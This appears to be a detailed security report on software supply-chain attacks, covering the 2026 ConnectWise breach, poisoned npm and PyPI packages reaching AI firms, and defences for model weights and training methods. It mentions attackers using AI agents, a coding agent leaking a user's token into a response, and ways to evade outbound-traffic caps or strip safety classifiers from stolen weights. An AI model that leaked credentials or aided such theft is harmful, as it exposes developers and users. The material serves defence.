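| Successful sign-ins, by 19 October | More than 300 | Huntress |
| Attackers explored the tenant or changed accounts, roles or credentials | "Multiple" | Microsoft |
| Attackers took data | No figure | – |

The FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) points out that Microsoft wrote only that the group used ARTEX to "attempt to sign-in" to them. Attempts could not succeed in tenants without the application. On the same day, the attackers separately tried 16 organisations in policy, national security, trade and critical minerals, and most of these attempts failed because the organisations did not have the application.

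Microsoft's post also gives a rate of 2,900 attempts per minute for the sign-ins at the 2,250 tenants. It gives the same rate for the peak of the password guessing on 11 October, so the figure probably describes the guessing. For the stolen application credentials, Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports just over 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, which is slower but still far too fast for a person to interrupt.

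The 300 organisations were at risk because the credential allowed its holder to read mail and files, but Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* treats the 300 successes as 300 compromised organisations. The security company Todyl examined nine affected tenants and found only sign-ins, with no new accounts, changed passwords or added permissions, according to TecnoAndroid's *ConnectWise Cloud Backup violato* ("ConnectWise Cloud Backup breached"). Huntress found no sign that anyone had opened email or files in the one tenant it studied closely, but warned that Microsoft doesn't record some kinds of reading by applications, so theft could have left no trace.

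Changes that look hostile can have an innocent cause. In roughly 50 tenants, other ConnectWise applications gave themselves administrator roles. The software signature on those events matched ConnectWise's own applications, so Huntress thought the company's normal automation was probably responsible. ConnectWise had not confirmed this by 19 October.

### How the intruders made their access last

In one clearly hostile case, hours before the main sweep, a ConnectWise application for managing Microsoft Teams made itself a global administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant. Within about five minutes, it had added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other trusted applications. One was a tool for service providers and the other belonged to Huntress. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* quotes Huntress as saying it saw the same procedure in a second tenant.

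If this customer had changed every employee's password, the intruders' new credentials would still have worked, because they belonged to applications. Cancelling ConnectWise's stolen credential and shutting down its applications would not have disabled those new credentials either. The intruders could have returned months later through a tool that nobody had linked to ConnectWise.

Intruders who start from employees' accounts use the same technique. In a separate case that Microsoft (2026) described in May, a group it calls Storm-2949 hijacked several accounts, then tried to add credentials to an application so that its access would no longer depend on those accounts. The attempt failed because the group lacked the necessary permissions.

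To remove such an intruder, the customer should disable the vendor's applications without deleting them, which stops new sign-ins and keeps the settings for investigators. It should then go through every application in the tenant, whoever made it, and remove any credential that nobody can explain. Huntress advised looking for credentials added since 13 October. ConnectWise also told customers to check for:

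- New administrator roles, application owners and approved permissions.
- Changed trust settings that let an outside login system vouch for users.
- Rules that forward mail or give someone else access to a mailbox.
- Any other account that the intruders used or changed.

Application sign-ins appear in a separate log from user sign-ins. An administrator who checks only the default view, which shows user sign-ins, will miss any suspicious sign-ins by applications.

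After the clean-up, the customer should wait for old access tokens to expire and then check again. ConnectWise warned that tokens issued before its shutdown might still work for a while. An intruder with such a token could add another credential after the first check.

### How ConnectWise responded

ConnectWise discovered the problem on 15 October and published a first notice the next day. At 05:00 UTC on 17 October, almost 47 hours after the main sweep began, it shut off Cloud Backup, and it suspended two related services about eight hours later. It also disabled seven application identities and invalidated the shared credentials. The delay mattered less for customers the attackers had already reached, because five minutes had been enough to plant new credentials.

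ConnectWise's chief executive, Manny Rivelo, said that containing the application connections did not remove access already set up inside customers' systems, according to Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*. The company said it could not see into customers' tenants, so it published a guide for service providers to use in each one. Many affected businesses had no direct relationship with ConnectWise and had to rely on a provider or reseller to pass on the warning.

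The shutdown also stopped scheduled backups and prevented customers from restoring data. ConnectWise began a phased restoration of the service on 22 October and, as IBTimes UK reports, planned to start bringing service providers back on 26 October. The stored copies were encrypted, and ConnectWise found no evidence that anyone had opened them. Customers should keep a second copy of their most important data somewhere the backup vendor doesn't control, because without one they may hesitate to cut the vendor off.

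### Listing and limiting vendors' access

A customer can prepare for this kind of breach by listing every vendor application in its tenant. For each one, it should record what the application can do, who approved it, which credentials it has, when they expire and when it last signed in. Focused Hunts' *Storm-0940* (2026) names the application inventory, the approval record and the application sign-in log as sources for these details. The list also has to cover remote-support tools, accounts created for the vendor's engineers, and extensions to other products.

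Customers can easily forget which extensions they have installed. On 11 November 2026, an intruder used several organisations' control panels for ScreenConnect, ConnectWise's remote-support product, to install malicious software on at least 288 machines at 48 organisations. IT Masters Mag's *Ataque a ScreenConnect compromete casi 300 equipos* ("Attack on ScreenConnect compromises almost 300 machines") reports that Huntress traced this to another company's extension, which bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts and second login factor. Most installations of the extension seemed to be left over from an old project. About a third of the machines were compromised within ten minutes, so removing the extension beforehand was the only realistic defence for them.

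Once the customer has the list, it should remove any application that nobody uses and question broad permissions on the rest. Microsoft thought the attackers had probably abused the ConnectWise application's permission to change the company directory. Backup software needs to read mail and files every day, but needs to write them only when it restores something. If the vendor can split these tasks between two applications, the customer can leave the one that writes disabled except during a restore.

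Some vendor access has to stay, so the customer needs alarms for its misuse. An alarm for when a vendor's application signs in from outside the vendor's usual network would have been especially useful in October, as would one for when an application gives itself an administrator role. The second alarm should automatically disable the application, since the intruders needed only about five minutes. Where the cloud service allows it, the customer can also block sign-ins from outside the vendor's usual network.

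Customers should add separate protection against deletion, such as the resource locks that limited the damage in the Azure attack Biometric Update described. The main burst of destruction in that attack lasted only about seven minutes.

### An example with 40 devices and two engineers

Suppose an organisation learns that the vendor of its 40 network devices has lost source code and bug reports. Its two engineers can do 12 hours of work a day between them. Updating a device takes three hours, including tests. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

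Two of the devices face the internet and are too old for the vendor to support. Ten others run login portals for staff who work from home. Twelve more face the internet for other reasons, and three of those have a management page that anyone can reach. The remaining 16 are reachable only from inside the organisation.

| Order | Devices | Work | Total hours | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 with an open management page | Block the page | 1.5 | Day 1 |
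| 2 | All 40 | Save logs and settings | 4 | Day 1 |
| 3 | 2 unsupported | Disconnect | 6 | Day 1 |
| 4 | 10 with login portals | Update | 30 | Day 4 |
| 5 | 12 others facing the internet | Update | 36 | Day 7 |
| 6 | The 15 from rows 1, 3 and 4 | Search for intruders | 30 | Day 9 |
| 7 | 16 internal | Update | 48 | Day 13 |

The engineers start with the work that removes the most risk per hour. Blocking internet access to a management page takes half an hour and closes a route that attackers can find by scanning. They secure login portals before other internet-facing devices because the portals have to process messages from people who have not logged in. The F5 flaw that turned out to be much worse than its original rating was in this kind of component.

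The search comes before the internal updates because an intruder who is already inside is a bigger danger than a flaw that outsiders can't reach. If the engineers see any sign of an intruder on a device before the search, they should isolate the device and copy its disk before updating it. They should also update an internal device sooner if it holds particularly valuable keys.

Many teams prefer to update internal devices first because a failed update there annoys fewer people, but this order can raise the chance of a break-in. Suppose that each day an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into any given login portal that still needs the update, a 1 in 2,000 chance for each other internet-facing device, and a 1 in 20,000 chance for each internal device. The chance of at least one break-in during the updates is about 7% if the engineers follow the order in the table. It is about 13%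 if they do the same work but update the internal devices first and the login portals last.

The organisation updates all its supported internet-facing devices within seven days, the time the F5 directive allowed for the main products. It could not have updated all 38 devices in that time. If the vendor's notice gave a shorter deadline, the organisation would have to hire help or switch some devices off.

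### Whether to leave the vendor

Customers who drop a breached vendor may move to one that is no safer. CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) warned that attackers might have stolen application secrets from Commvault, another company that backs up Microsoft 365. A customer that left Commvault for ConnectWise after that warning would have faced the same problem 17 months later. Remote-management software has a similar history. According to The Record, a 2021 attack through Kaseya's product first hit 60 of its direct customers and then about 1,500 businesses downstream.

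Switching also carries a risk of its own, because both vendors have access during the move. Let *a* be the yearly chance that a breach at the current vendor reaches the customer, *b* the same chance for the new vendor, *o* the number of years in which both have access, and *T* the number of years the customer is planning for. If these chances are small, the total risk is about *aT* for staying and *ao* + *bT* for switching. Switching helps only if

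*b* < *a*(1 − *o*/*T*).

A customer that takes six months to switch vendors is exposed to both during the move. Over a three-year plan, switching lowers the customer's total risk only if the new vendor is at least 17% less risky than the old one. Few customers can measure vendors' security that accurately, and a vendor that has never announced a breach may have failed to notice one.

The objection is weaker when a vendor's problems keep recurring. ConnectWise disclosed in May 2025 that a suspected state group had affected a "very small number" of ScreenConnect customers, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack on ConnectWise believed to be nation-state threat actor*. The Cloud Backup attack followed in October 2026. Two incidents in different products justify harder questions, though they don't prove that a company is unusually careless, especially one that attackers have such good reasons to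 target. A customer should ask how the credential leaked, whether one credential still opens every tenant, and whether an outside firm has checked the repairs. A vendor's inability to answer within a few months is a better reason to leave than the breach itself.

Deciding whether to replace a product is easier when it is unsupported, because the vendor will not fix the flaws that a thief finds in its code. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* (2026) describes a February 2026 directive that covers firewalls, routers and load balancers such as BIG-IP. The directive gave agencies three months to list the unsupported devices on their networks, a year to replace those whose support had already ended and 18 months to remove all they had identified.

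For most other products, the customer should first reduce the vendor's access, which limits the damage from a breach at this vendor or the next. A customer that does leave has to cancel the contract and also remove the old vendor's applications, accounts and remote-support tools. ConnectWise's instructions in October covered tenants with dormant SkyKick connections, where an unused service might still have had permission to read the mail.

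## Where vendor breaches reach the software that AI systems run on

Companies that build or run AI models buy software from outside vendors, and a breach at any of those vendors can spread to its customers. The intruder's access then depends on what the vendor's software does.

### From a question to an answer

A question typed into a chatbot first arrives at a load balancer, such as F5's BIG-IP or NGINX, which shares traffic among servers. The chatbot's operator may then send the question through a gateway, a program that holds keys to many AI models and passes each question to one of them. A model-serving program runs the model on the question and returns the answer. It controls the chips through drivers, and the chips run their own software, called firmware. The machines often belong to a cloud provider, whose identity service determines which people and programs may use them.

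Other software is involved before anyone asks the model a question. Training frameworks such as PyTorch run the calculations that train the model. Engineers write code with AI coding assistants and use public packages, free components that other people publish. Data contractors hire people to write and grade examples for the model to learn from.

The table shows what an intruder could reach by altering each maker's product or misusing the maker's access to its customers. Stealing the maker's source code would make this easier but would not be enough by itself. The entries are based on what each kind of software does, and in most cases a careful customer can limit what an intruder could reach.

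| Layer | Model weights | Prompts and answers | Keys | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and firmware | Yes, for any model on the machine | Yes | Those in the machine's memory | Yes |
| Cloud and identity services | Yes, by posing as an account that can read them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training frameworks | Yes, for the model in training | Training data, but not users' questions | Those on the training machines | Yes |
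| Model-serving programs | Yes, for the model they run | Yes | Those on the server | Yes |
| Gateways | Only if a stolen key opens the storage | Yes | Yes, for many models at once | Yes, at the customer's expense |
| Load balancers | No | Yes, if they decrypt the traffic | Users' login tokens and the website's private key | No |
| Public packages | Whatever the program or machine that installs them can reach | The same | The same | The same |
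| Coding assistants | Only if the engineer's account can read them | Engineers' prompts and source code | The engineer's logins | Whatever those logins allow |
| Data contractors | No | Training examples and grading instructions | Any that clients have given them | No |

Drivers and serving programs offer the most direct route to the weights, because a machine has to hold the weights in usable form to run the model. The attacks described below came through packages and a gateway instead, probably because these are easier to break into. For example, the security of a package with millions of users may depend on the security of one maintainer's laptop.

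### How a poisoned package works

Programmers download packages from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Most packages depend on others, so installing one can bring in dozens that the programmer never chose.

To poison a package, an attacker first steals a login or token that can publish it. The attacker then releases a new version, often the genuine program with one extra file. The project's public source code may remain unchanged. When a developer or build server next installs the package without specifying an exact version, the installer fetches the newest one. The malicious code runs, collects passwords, keys and tokens from the machine, and sends them to the attacker. If these include another project's publishing token, the attacker can poison that project too.

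On 17 November 2026, someone added a credential stealer to Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the toolkit kept working normally while the added code ran every time Python started, even in programs that didn't use the toolkit. The code also requested new access tokens from cloud services, though nobody has confirmed that it got any. Replacing stored passwords would not cancel such tokens.

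PyPI blocked the first malicious version after 31 minutes. Two minutes later, the attacker uploaded another one, which stayed available for about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimated from the usual download rate that people might have downloaded the malicious versions about 150 times.

### Axios

Programs use Axios to request data over the web, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). Attackers used a false identity, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting to get malware onto the computer of Axios's lead maintainer, and from there they took the maintainer's npm login.

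On 31 March 2026, the attackers published two malicious versions of the Axios NPM package. Each brought in an extra package, named to resemble a genuine encryption package, that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS or Linux and then tried to delete its traces. The malicious versions were available from 00:21 to 03:20 UTC, according to Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*.

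Larsen and colleagues at Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that hacks for money. Their best evidence was the backdoor, which resembled an earlier one from the same group, even sharing an unusual label in its web traffic. The attackers' server was also linked to a VPN address that the group had used before. Microsoft and CrowdStrike also blamed North Korean groups, using their own names for them.

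At 100 million downloads a week, Axios would get about 1.8 million downloads in an average three hours. Most of those may have been of older, safe versions, because many projects specify an exact version. Two security companies, neither of which can see every victim, have confirmed far less damage than the download figures suggest. Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines, and Wiz saw the malicious version run in 3% of affected environments, SecurityWeek reported.

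OpenAI was among those that ran the malicious version of Axios. An automated process that signed OpenAI's Mac applications, including ChatGPT, downloaded it while the process had access to the signing certificate. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded from the order of events that the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update by 8 May, 38 days after the attack. In the meantime, it stopped Apple's system from approving any new software signed with the old certificate, so Macs would have blocked a fake ChatGPT application by default.

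OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. Nothing published about the attack suggests that the North Korean group was targeting OpenAI. The group poisoned a widely used package, and OpenAI happened to install it while its signing certificate was accessible.

### From a security scanner to an AI data contractor

A week before the Axios attack, criminals inserted malicious code into the AI gateway LiteLLM. They started with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many developers run Trivy automatically on their build servers, which often hold secrets.

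According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers used a mistake in Trivy's automated build settings to steal a powerful access token in late February. Aqua discovered this and replaced its credentials on 1 March, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used a credential that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool to point to malicious code, so customers using those labels would run it even if they hadn't changed versions. The malicious code ran before the real scan, and the results looked normal because the scan still ran.

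Aqua removed the malicious files about three hours later. On 22 March the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua said it had no indication that its commercial products were affected. It builds them on separate systems and adopts new Trivy code only after a delay and review.

The secrets stolen through Trivy opened other systems:

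- On 19 March the attackers got a key to a European Commission cloud account, which gave them control of other Commission accounts, according to CERT-EU. Data belonging to at least 29 other EU bodies may have been affected.
- On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company said it believed the attack had started with the copy of Trivy in its own build process.
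- Through LiteLLM, the attack reached Mercor, a contractor that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

It is less clear what Mercor lost. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and published samples. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with the company and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. The customers evidently took the risk to their training methods seriously, but their response doesn't prove that anyone stole those methods.

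Estimates of the whole campaign's size also vary. Australian investigators count more than 1,000 compromised organisations and more than 500,000 exposed credentials. The security company Hudson Rock linked one stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains, but a company could appear there because one of its suppliers was hacked.

TeamPCP, the criminal group that later stole GitHub's source code, was behind the campaign. In August 2026 Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with being among its main members, according to The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*. Neither has been convicted. Vicens's *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* reports, citing an FBI advisory, that some of the victims later faced extortion.

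A state could do the same with less chance of discovery. TeamPCP drew attention by publishing Aqua's code and working with extortion gangs. An intelligence service with the same half a million credentials could pick out the few that belonged to AI developers and use them slowly. The campaign needed stolen tokens and patience, but no zero-days, and a state could also buy the credentials from criminals. North Korea's attack on Axios shows that at least one state already poisons packages.

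### The second attack on LiteLLM

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM published another malicious version. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that this time its own system had built and signed it. The attackers had broken into a copy of the gateway that LiteLLM used internally and had left open to the internet. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traced the entry to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked.

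The gateway's logs contained GitHub access tokens belonging to LiteLLM's engineers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how the attackers used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second engineer's to approve the release, and a third's to delete records of what they had done.

The only visible clue was the repository name in the provenance record, which shows where a release came from. The name was "Berri-AI" instead of the genuine "BerriAI". An automated check against the expected name would have rejected the release.

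About four and a half hours after the malware sent off its first stolen credentials, the attackers began checking which ones gave access to AI models on Amazon's cloud. They appear to have been preparing to use the models at the victims' expense. Nobody has publicly tied this attack to a state.

### Do coding agents make this worse?

AI coding agents can choose and install a package, then continue working without anyone reviewing the choice. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) reports how the security company Bloom Security thinks this affects supply-chain attacks. But the flaw was in npm's publishing system, so it would have put human developers who installed one of those packages at just as much risk.

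The best-known measurements concern software packages that language models invent. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined 576,000 pieces of code written by 16 models. Commercial models invented at least 5% of the packages they recommended, and openly available models invented about 22%. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install the package. Many of the names were predictable, since 43% appeared in all ten runs when the researchers repeated a prompt.

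These results probably overstate the danger from today's agents. The models tested are now at least two years old, and they only wrote code, whereas an agent can look up whether a package exists. The claim that agents choose worse packages than people do is plausible but weakly supported. To settle it, researchers would have to give agents and human developers the same tasks and count how often each installed something malicious.

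A stronger argument is that agents install packages more often. Suppose a poisoned version is available for three hours on one day, and someone installs the newest version at a random time that day. The chance of getting the poisoned one is about 12%. With five installations at independent times it is about 49%, and with 20 it is about 93%. An agent that sets up a new machine for every task could easily reach 20. (This assumes that nobody has specified an exact version.)

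Coding assistants also bring in packages of their own. An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch was the first to report the malicious LiteLLM version in March. The company had received it through an extension for the coding assistant Cursor, although nobody had asked for LiteLLM.

Another risk is that assistants hold valuable logins. The malware in the October attack searched for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. LiteLLM also found cases where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, put a user's GitHub token in a response. A gateway that records responses then stores the token in its logs.

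Running an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, helps against a malicious package only if the package is installed there too. On 8 October 2026, someone put malware in the package that developers use to connect to Tensorlake, a service for running AI agents in sandboxes. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) points out that developers install this package on their own machines, outside the sandbox, so the malware could search those machines for credentials.

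### What an AI team should do first

The cheapest measures, and those the others depend on, come first. The costs are rough estimates for a team of 20 engineers.

The team should keep an inventory of every package it uses, including those that other packages bring in, along with its build tools, coding assistants, extensions and contractors. A list of only what goes into the finished product would have left out Trivy, which checks the product but isn't part of it. The inventory takes one engineer about a week to make, then a few hours a month to maintain.

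A team can reduce its exposure by removing software it doesn't need. In May 2026, attackers put malicious code in Mistral AI's official Python package. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, but it was unaffected because it contacts the service directly instead of using the package.

Pinning a package means telling the installer to accept only one exact version of it. In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe because LiteLLM had pinned the packages in it. Pinning to a version label is not enough for tools that run straight from a GitHub repository, because attackers can change the labels, as they did with Trivy. Aqua Security recommends pinning such tools to the version's Git identifier, which changes if the code does.

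Pinned packages don't update automatically, so someone has to spend a few hours a week reviewing new versions. If nobody does, the team will keep running packages with known flaws.

**Wait before installing new releases.** Many installers have a setting that ignores any version younger than a chosen age. Defenders caught the malicious releases of 2026 quickly:

| Malicious release | Date in 2026 | How long it was available |
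|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 19 March | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI | 24 March | About 40 minutes |
| Axios | 31 March | 2 hours 59 minutes |
| Tensorlake | 8 October | Detected after about 11 minutes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI | 21 October | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 17 November | 31 minutes, then about 8 minutes |

A three-day wait would very probably have avoided all of them. The setting takes minutes to switch on for one project, but it has to cover every machine. OpenAI started introducing it after the Axios attack. Six weeks later, a poisoned package from the TanStack project infected two employees' devices that didn't have the setting yet. The malware took credentials from source-code repositories that also held signing certificates for OpenAI's applications, so the company had to replace its certificates again, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack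 npm supply chain attack* (2026).

The main drawback of delaying updates is that fixes arrive late. After its experience in March, FutureSearch began staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM, and later installed a version with a billing fault that LiteLLM had fixed three weeks earlier. With a three-day wait, FutureSearch would still have received the fix, so it is better to set the delay in days rather than releases. The team also needs a quick way to make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

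Waiting works less well against a patient attacker, and the table includes only attacks that someone noticed. In 2024, a contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, added a backdoor that stayed available for about five weeks. The contributor had first spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, an approach that a state would have good reason to copy.

In Help Net Security, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder advised teams to isolate their builds by installing packages only from an internal store of approved versions, deleting each build machine after one job, and blocking outgoing connections to any address not on an approved list. Malware that gets in then has little to steal and can't send it to an unapproved address. An internal store also stops a coding agent from installing a package whose name the agent invented.

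Code signing should run as a separate job that installs no outside software. In OpenAI's case, the malicious version of Axios would then have had no access to a signing certificate. Isolation might take two engineers a month, and builds will sometimes fail because an address they need is missing from the list of approved addresses.

Each application should have its own gateway key, with a spending limit and access only to the models it uses. Tokens for build machines should expire within an hour. The team should keep keys out of logs and cancel any that leak, starting with master keys. These changes also take a few weeks, and applications will occasionally stop working when a key expires.

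The Tensorlake malware could wipe the user's files if a stolen GitHub token was cancelled. Before cancelling any keys, the team should therefore disconnect the infected machine and save its disk, which takes only a few minutes.

**Developers should separate the serving software from the stored weights.** A serving program needs the weights of the model it runs, but not access to the storage that holds every model the developer has trained. A separate service can copy that model to the server at startup, which lets the developer block the serving program's account from the storage. An intruder who takes over the serving program could still copy that model, so the server also needs strict limits on how much data it can send out.

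This is the most expensive measure. It could take several engineers a few months, so a developer with valuable weights should begin the work alongside the inventory. It will also make new servers start more slowly. A team that only rents other companies' models can skip it.

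## What a thief gains from an AI developer's weights, code and methods

A thief who copies a finished AI model may be able to use it within days. Someone with only the training code still needs a large data centre and months of work to produce a model. An AI developer has to work out what each asset is worth to a thief before deciding how to protect it.

### Four assets

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model. Training code prepares the data and trains the model. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to build. Product code is the software customers use to access the model, such as the ChatGPT app or the coding agent Claude Code.

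| Asset | Size | Where the developer keeps it | What a thief needs to use it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | About a terabyte for a large model | A few storage systems and the servers that run the model | Enough AI chips to run the model | Until the thief can get an equally good model another way, perhaps 6 to 12 months |
| Training code | Hundreds of megabytes | Repositories, engineers' laptops and training machines | Thousands of AI chips, training data and engineers | A year or two |
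| Algorithmic insights | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Code, documents, chat messages and people's memories | Chips, data and people who know how to apply them | Weeks to years |
| Product code | Tens to hundreds of megabytes | Repositories and, in part, customers' machines | Ordinary computers | Months for design ideas, or until the vendor fixes any flaws in it |

Most of these sizes and lifetimes are rough estimates. The lifetime for weights assumes a Chinese thief and an American victim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A Chinese developer that stole the best American weights today could expect to build an equally good model on its own within about that time.

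Stolen weights are especially dangerous because some of the developer's safeguards are separate programs. In August 2026, Anthropic was offering Claude Fable 5 to the public but limiting Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions on hacking, to invited organisations. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the two have identical weights. They differ in their classifiers, which are programs that check requests and block dangerous ones. Anyone who copied Fable's weights would therefore also have Mythos, without any classifiers.

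A thief can use a stolen algorithmic insight to improve every model they build afterwards, although the insight itself is not something they can run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Someone who had stolen this idea before its inventors published it could have made any language model they trained much more useful.

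Training code contains many insights in working form, along with settings that engineers found by trial and error. Records of failed experiments save the thief from repeating them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million in computing. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A thief with another developer's code and notes could skip some of the research but would still have to pay for the final run.

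An AI developer may also hold discoveries that are valuable outside AI. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed findings by AI companies were a significant threat to encryption, though US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A spy who stole a short description of such a finding might be able to use it without training a model.

### Why a limit on outbound traffic protects weights but not code

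A developer can cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold its weights. The time a thief needs to copy a file is

*t* = 8*S* / *r*,

where *S* is the file's size in bytes and *r* is the cap in bits per second. At 10 megabits per second, copying one terabyte of weights takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. Copying 200 megabytes of training code takes 160 seconds, and a ten-kilobyte note describing a new method takes less than a hundredth of a second.

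Lowering the cap doesn't solve the problem for code. To make 200 megabytes take 9.3 days, the developer would have to set the cap at 2,000 bits per second, which is too low for engineers to do their jobs.

Even for weights, the cap only delays the theft so that someone has time to notice it. The average BRICKSTORM intruder stayed undiscovered for 393 days, long enough to copy that terabyte 42 times at the capped rate. The developer therefore also needs an alarm for any steady outbound transfer, and someone who responds to it within a day or two. The cap also has to apply to the combined traffic from all machines. If ten servers each have their own 10-megabit allowance, an intruder who controls all of them can copy the weights in about 22 hours. Compression can also make the weights much smaller, with some loss of quality, so the cap needs a wide margin.

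For code and insights, the main protection has to come earlier, by limiting who can read them.

### What a stolen method is worth

Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If a thief obtains methods that are *m* months ahead of their own, and the computing needed halves every *h* months, the theft is worth as much as multiplying their computing power by

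2^(*m*/*h*).

If better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model every eight months, stealing methods 18 months ahead multiplies the value of a thief's chips by 2^(18/8), or about 4.8. A thief with 50,000 AI chips could then train as good a model as about 238,000 chips would have produced with the old methods. A thief with 50 chips would have the equivalent of 238, far too few to train a leading model.

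This estimate depends heavily on the halving time. The same theft would be equivalent to having 2.8 times the computing power if the halving time were 12 months, and about 23 times if it were four months. The data behind the eight-month figure end in 2023, before developers began selling models that reason at length before answering, so the current rate could be quite different.

The formula also assumes that the thief gets everything the field would have learned in those 18 months. A single method is usually worth much less. If the whole gap of 6 to 12 months between American and Chinese models came from methods, stealing all of them would help as much as having about 1.7 to 2.8 times the computing power. Some of the gap presumably comes from chips, so the gain would be smaller.

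### RAND's scales of attack and defence

RAND introduced two matching five-step scales in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. One of them, operational capacity, describes how many people an attacker can assign to an operation, for how long, and with what budget.

| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
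| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of what is publicly known, for years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

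RAND puts employees in the same category as criminal gangs, OC3, even though employees have much less money, because they already have access and defending against them costs about as much.

The second scale, security level, runs from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, should probably stop an OC3 attacker. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that a system at that level "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

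The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for state-linked theft. RAND thinks the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a developer at SL3 can't assume it is too minor to be targeted. RAND's 2024 report put the market price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so an OC4 budget of $10 million would buy four even at the highest price.

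### How methods leak, and how compartments help

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the scales to algorithmic insights in July 2026. They list 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine categories. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights and six are new:

- Questioning staff without their realising what they are giving away.
- Recruiting or questioning former employees.
- Reading someone's screen over their shoulder.
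- Watching or listening from outside the building.
- Watching or listening from inside it.
- Poisoning training data so that a model later gives away secrets.

Most of the new theft methods work because a person can remember an insight and pass it on. A researcher could describe a new training technique over dinner, whereas nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. Some companies already guard against eavesdropping. In October 2024 Anthropic said it would start sweeping its offices for hidden devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

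The experts in the study thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and poisoned software packages. Most of these weaknesses also let intruders into ordinary software vendors.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization as the main defence, which means dividing secrets among small groups so that few people know more than one. The developer first decides which methods belong together and lists who needs each group of methods. At level 3, the login system enforces those lists. At level 4, the developer also encrypts each compartment separately, so that an administrator of one can't read another. At level 5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

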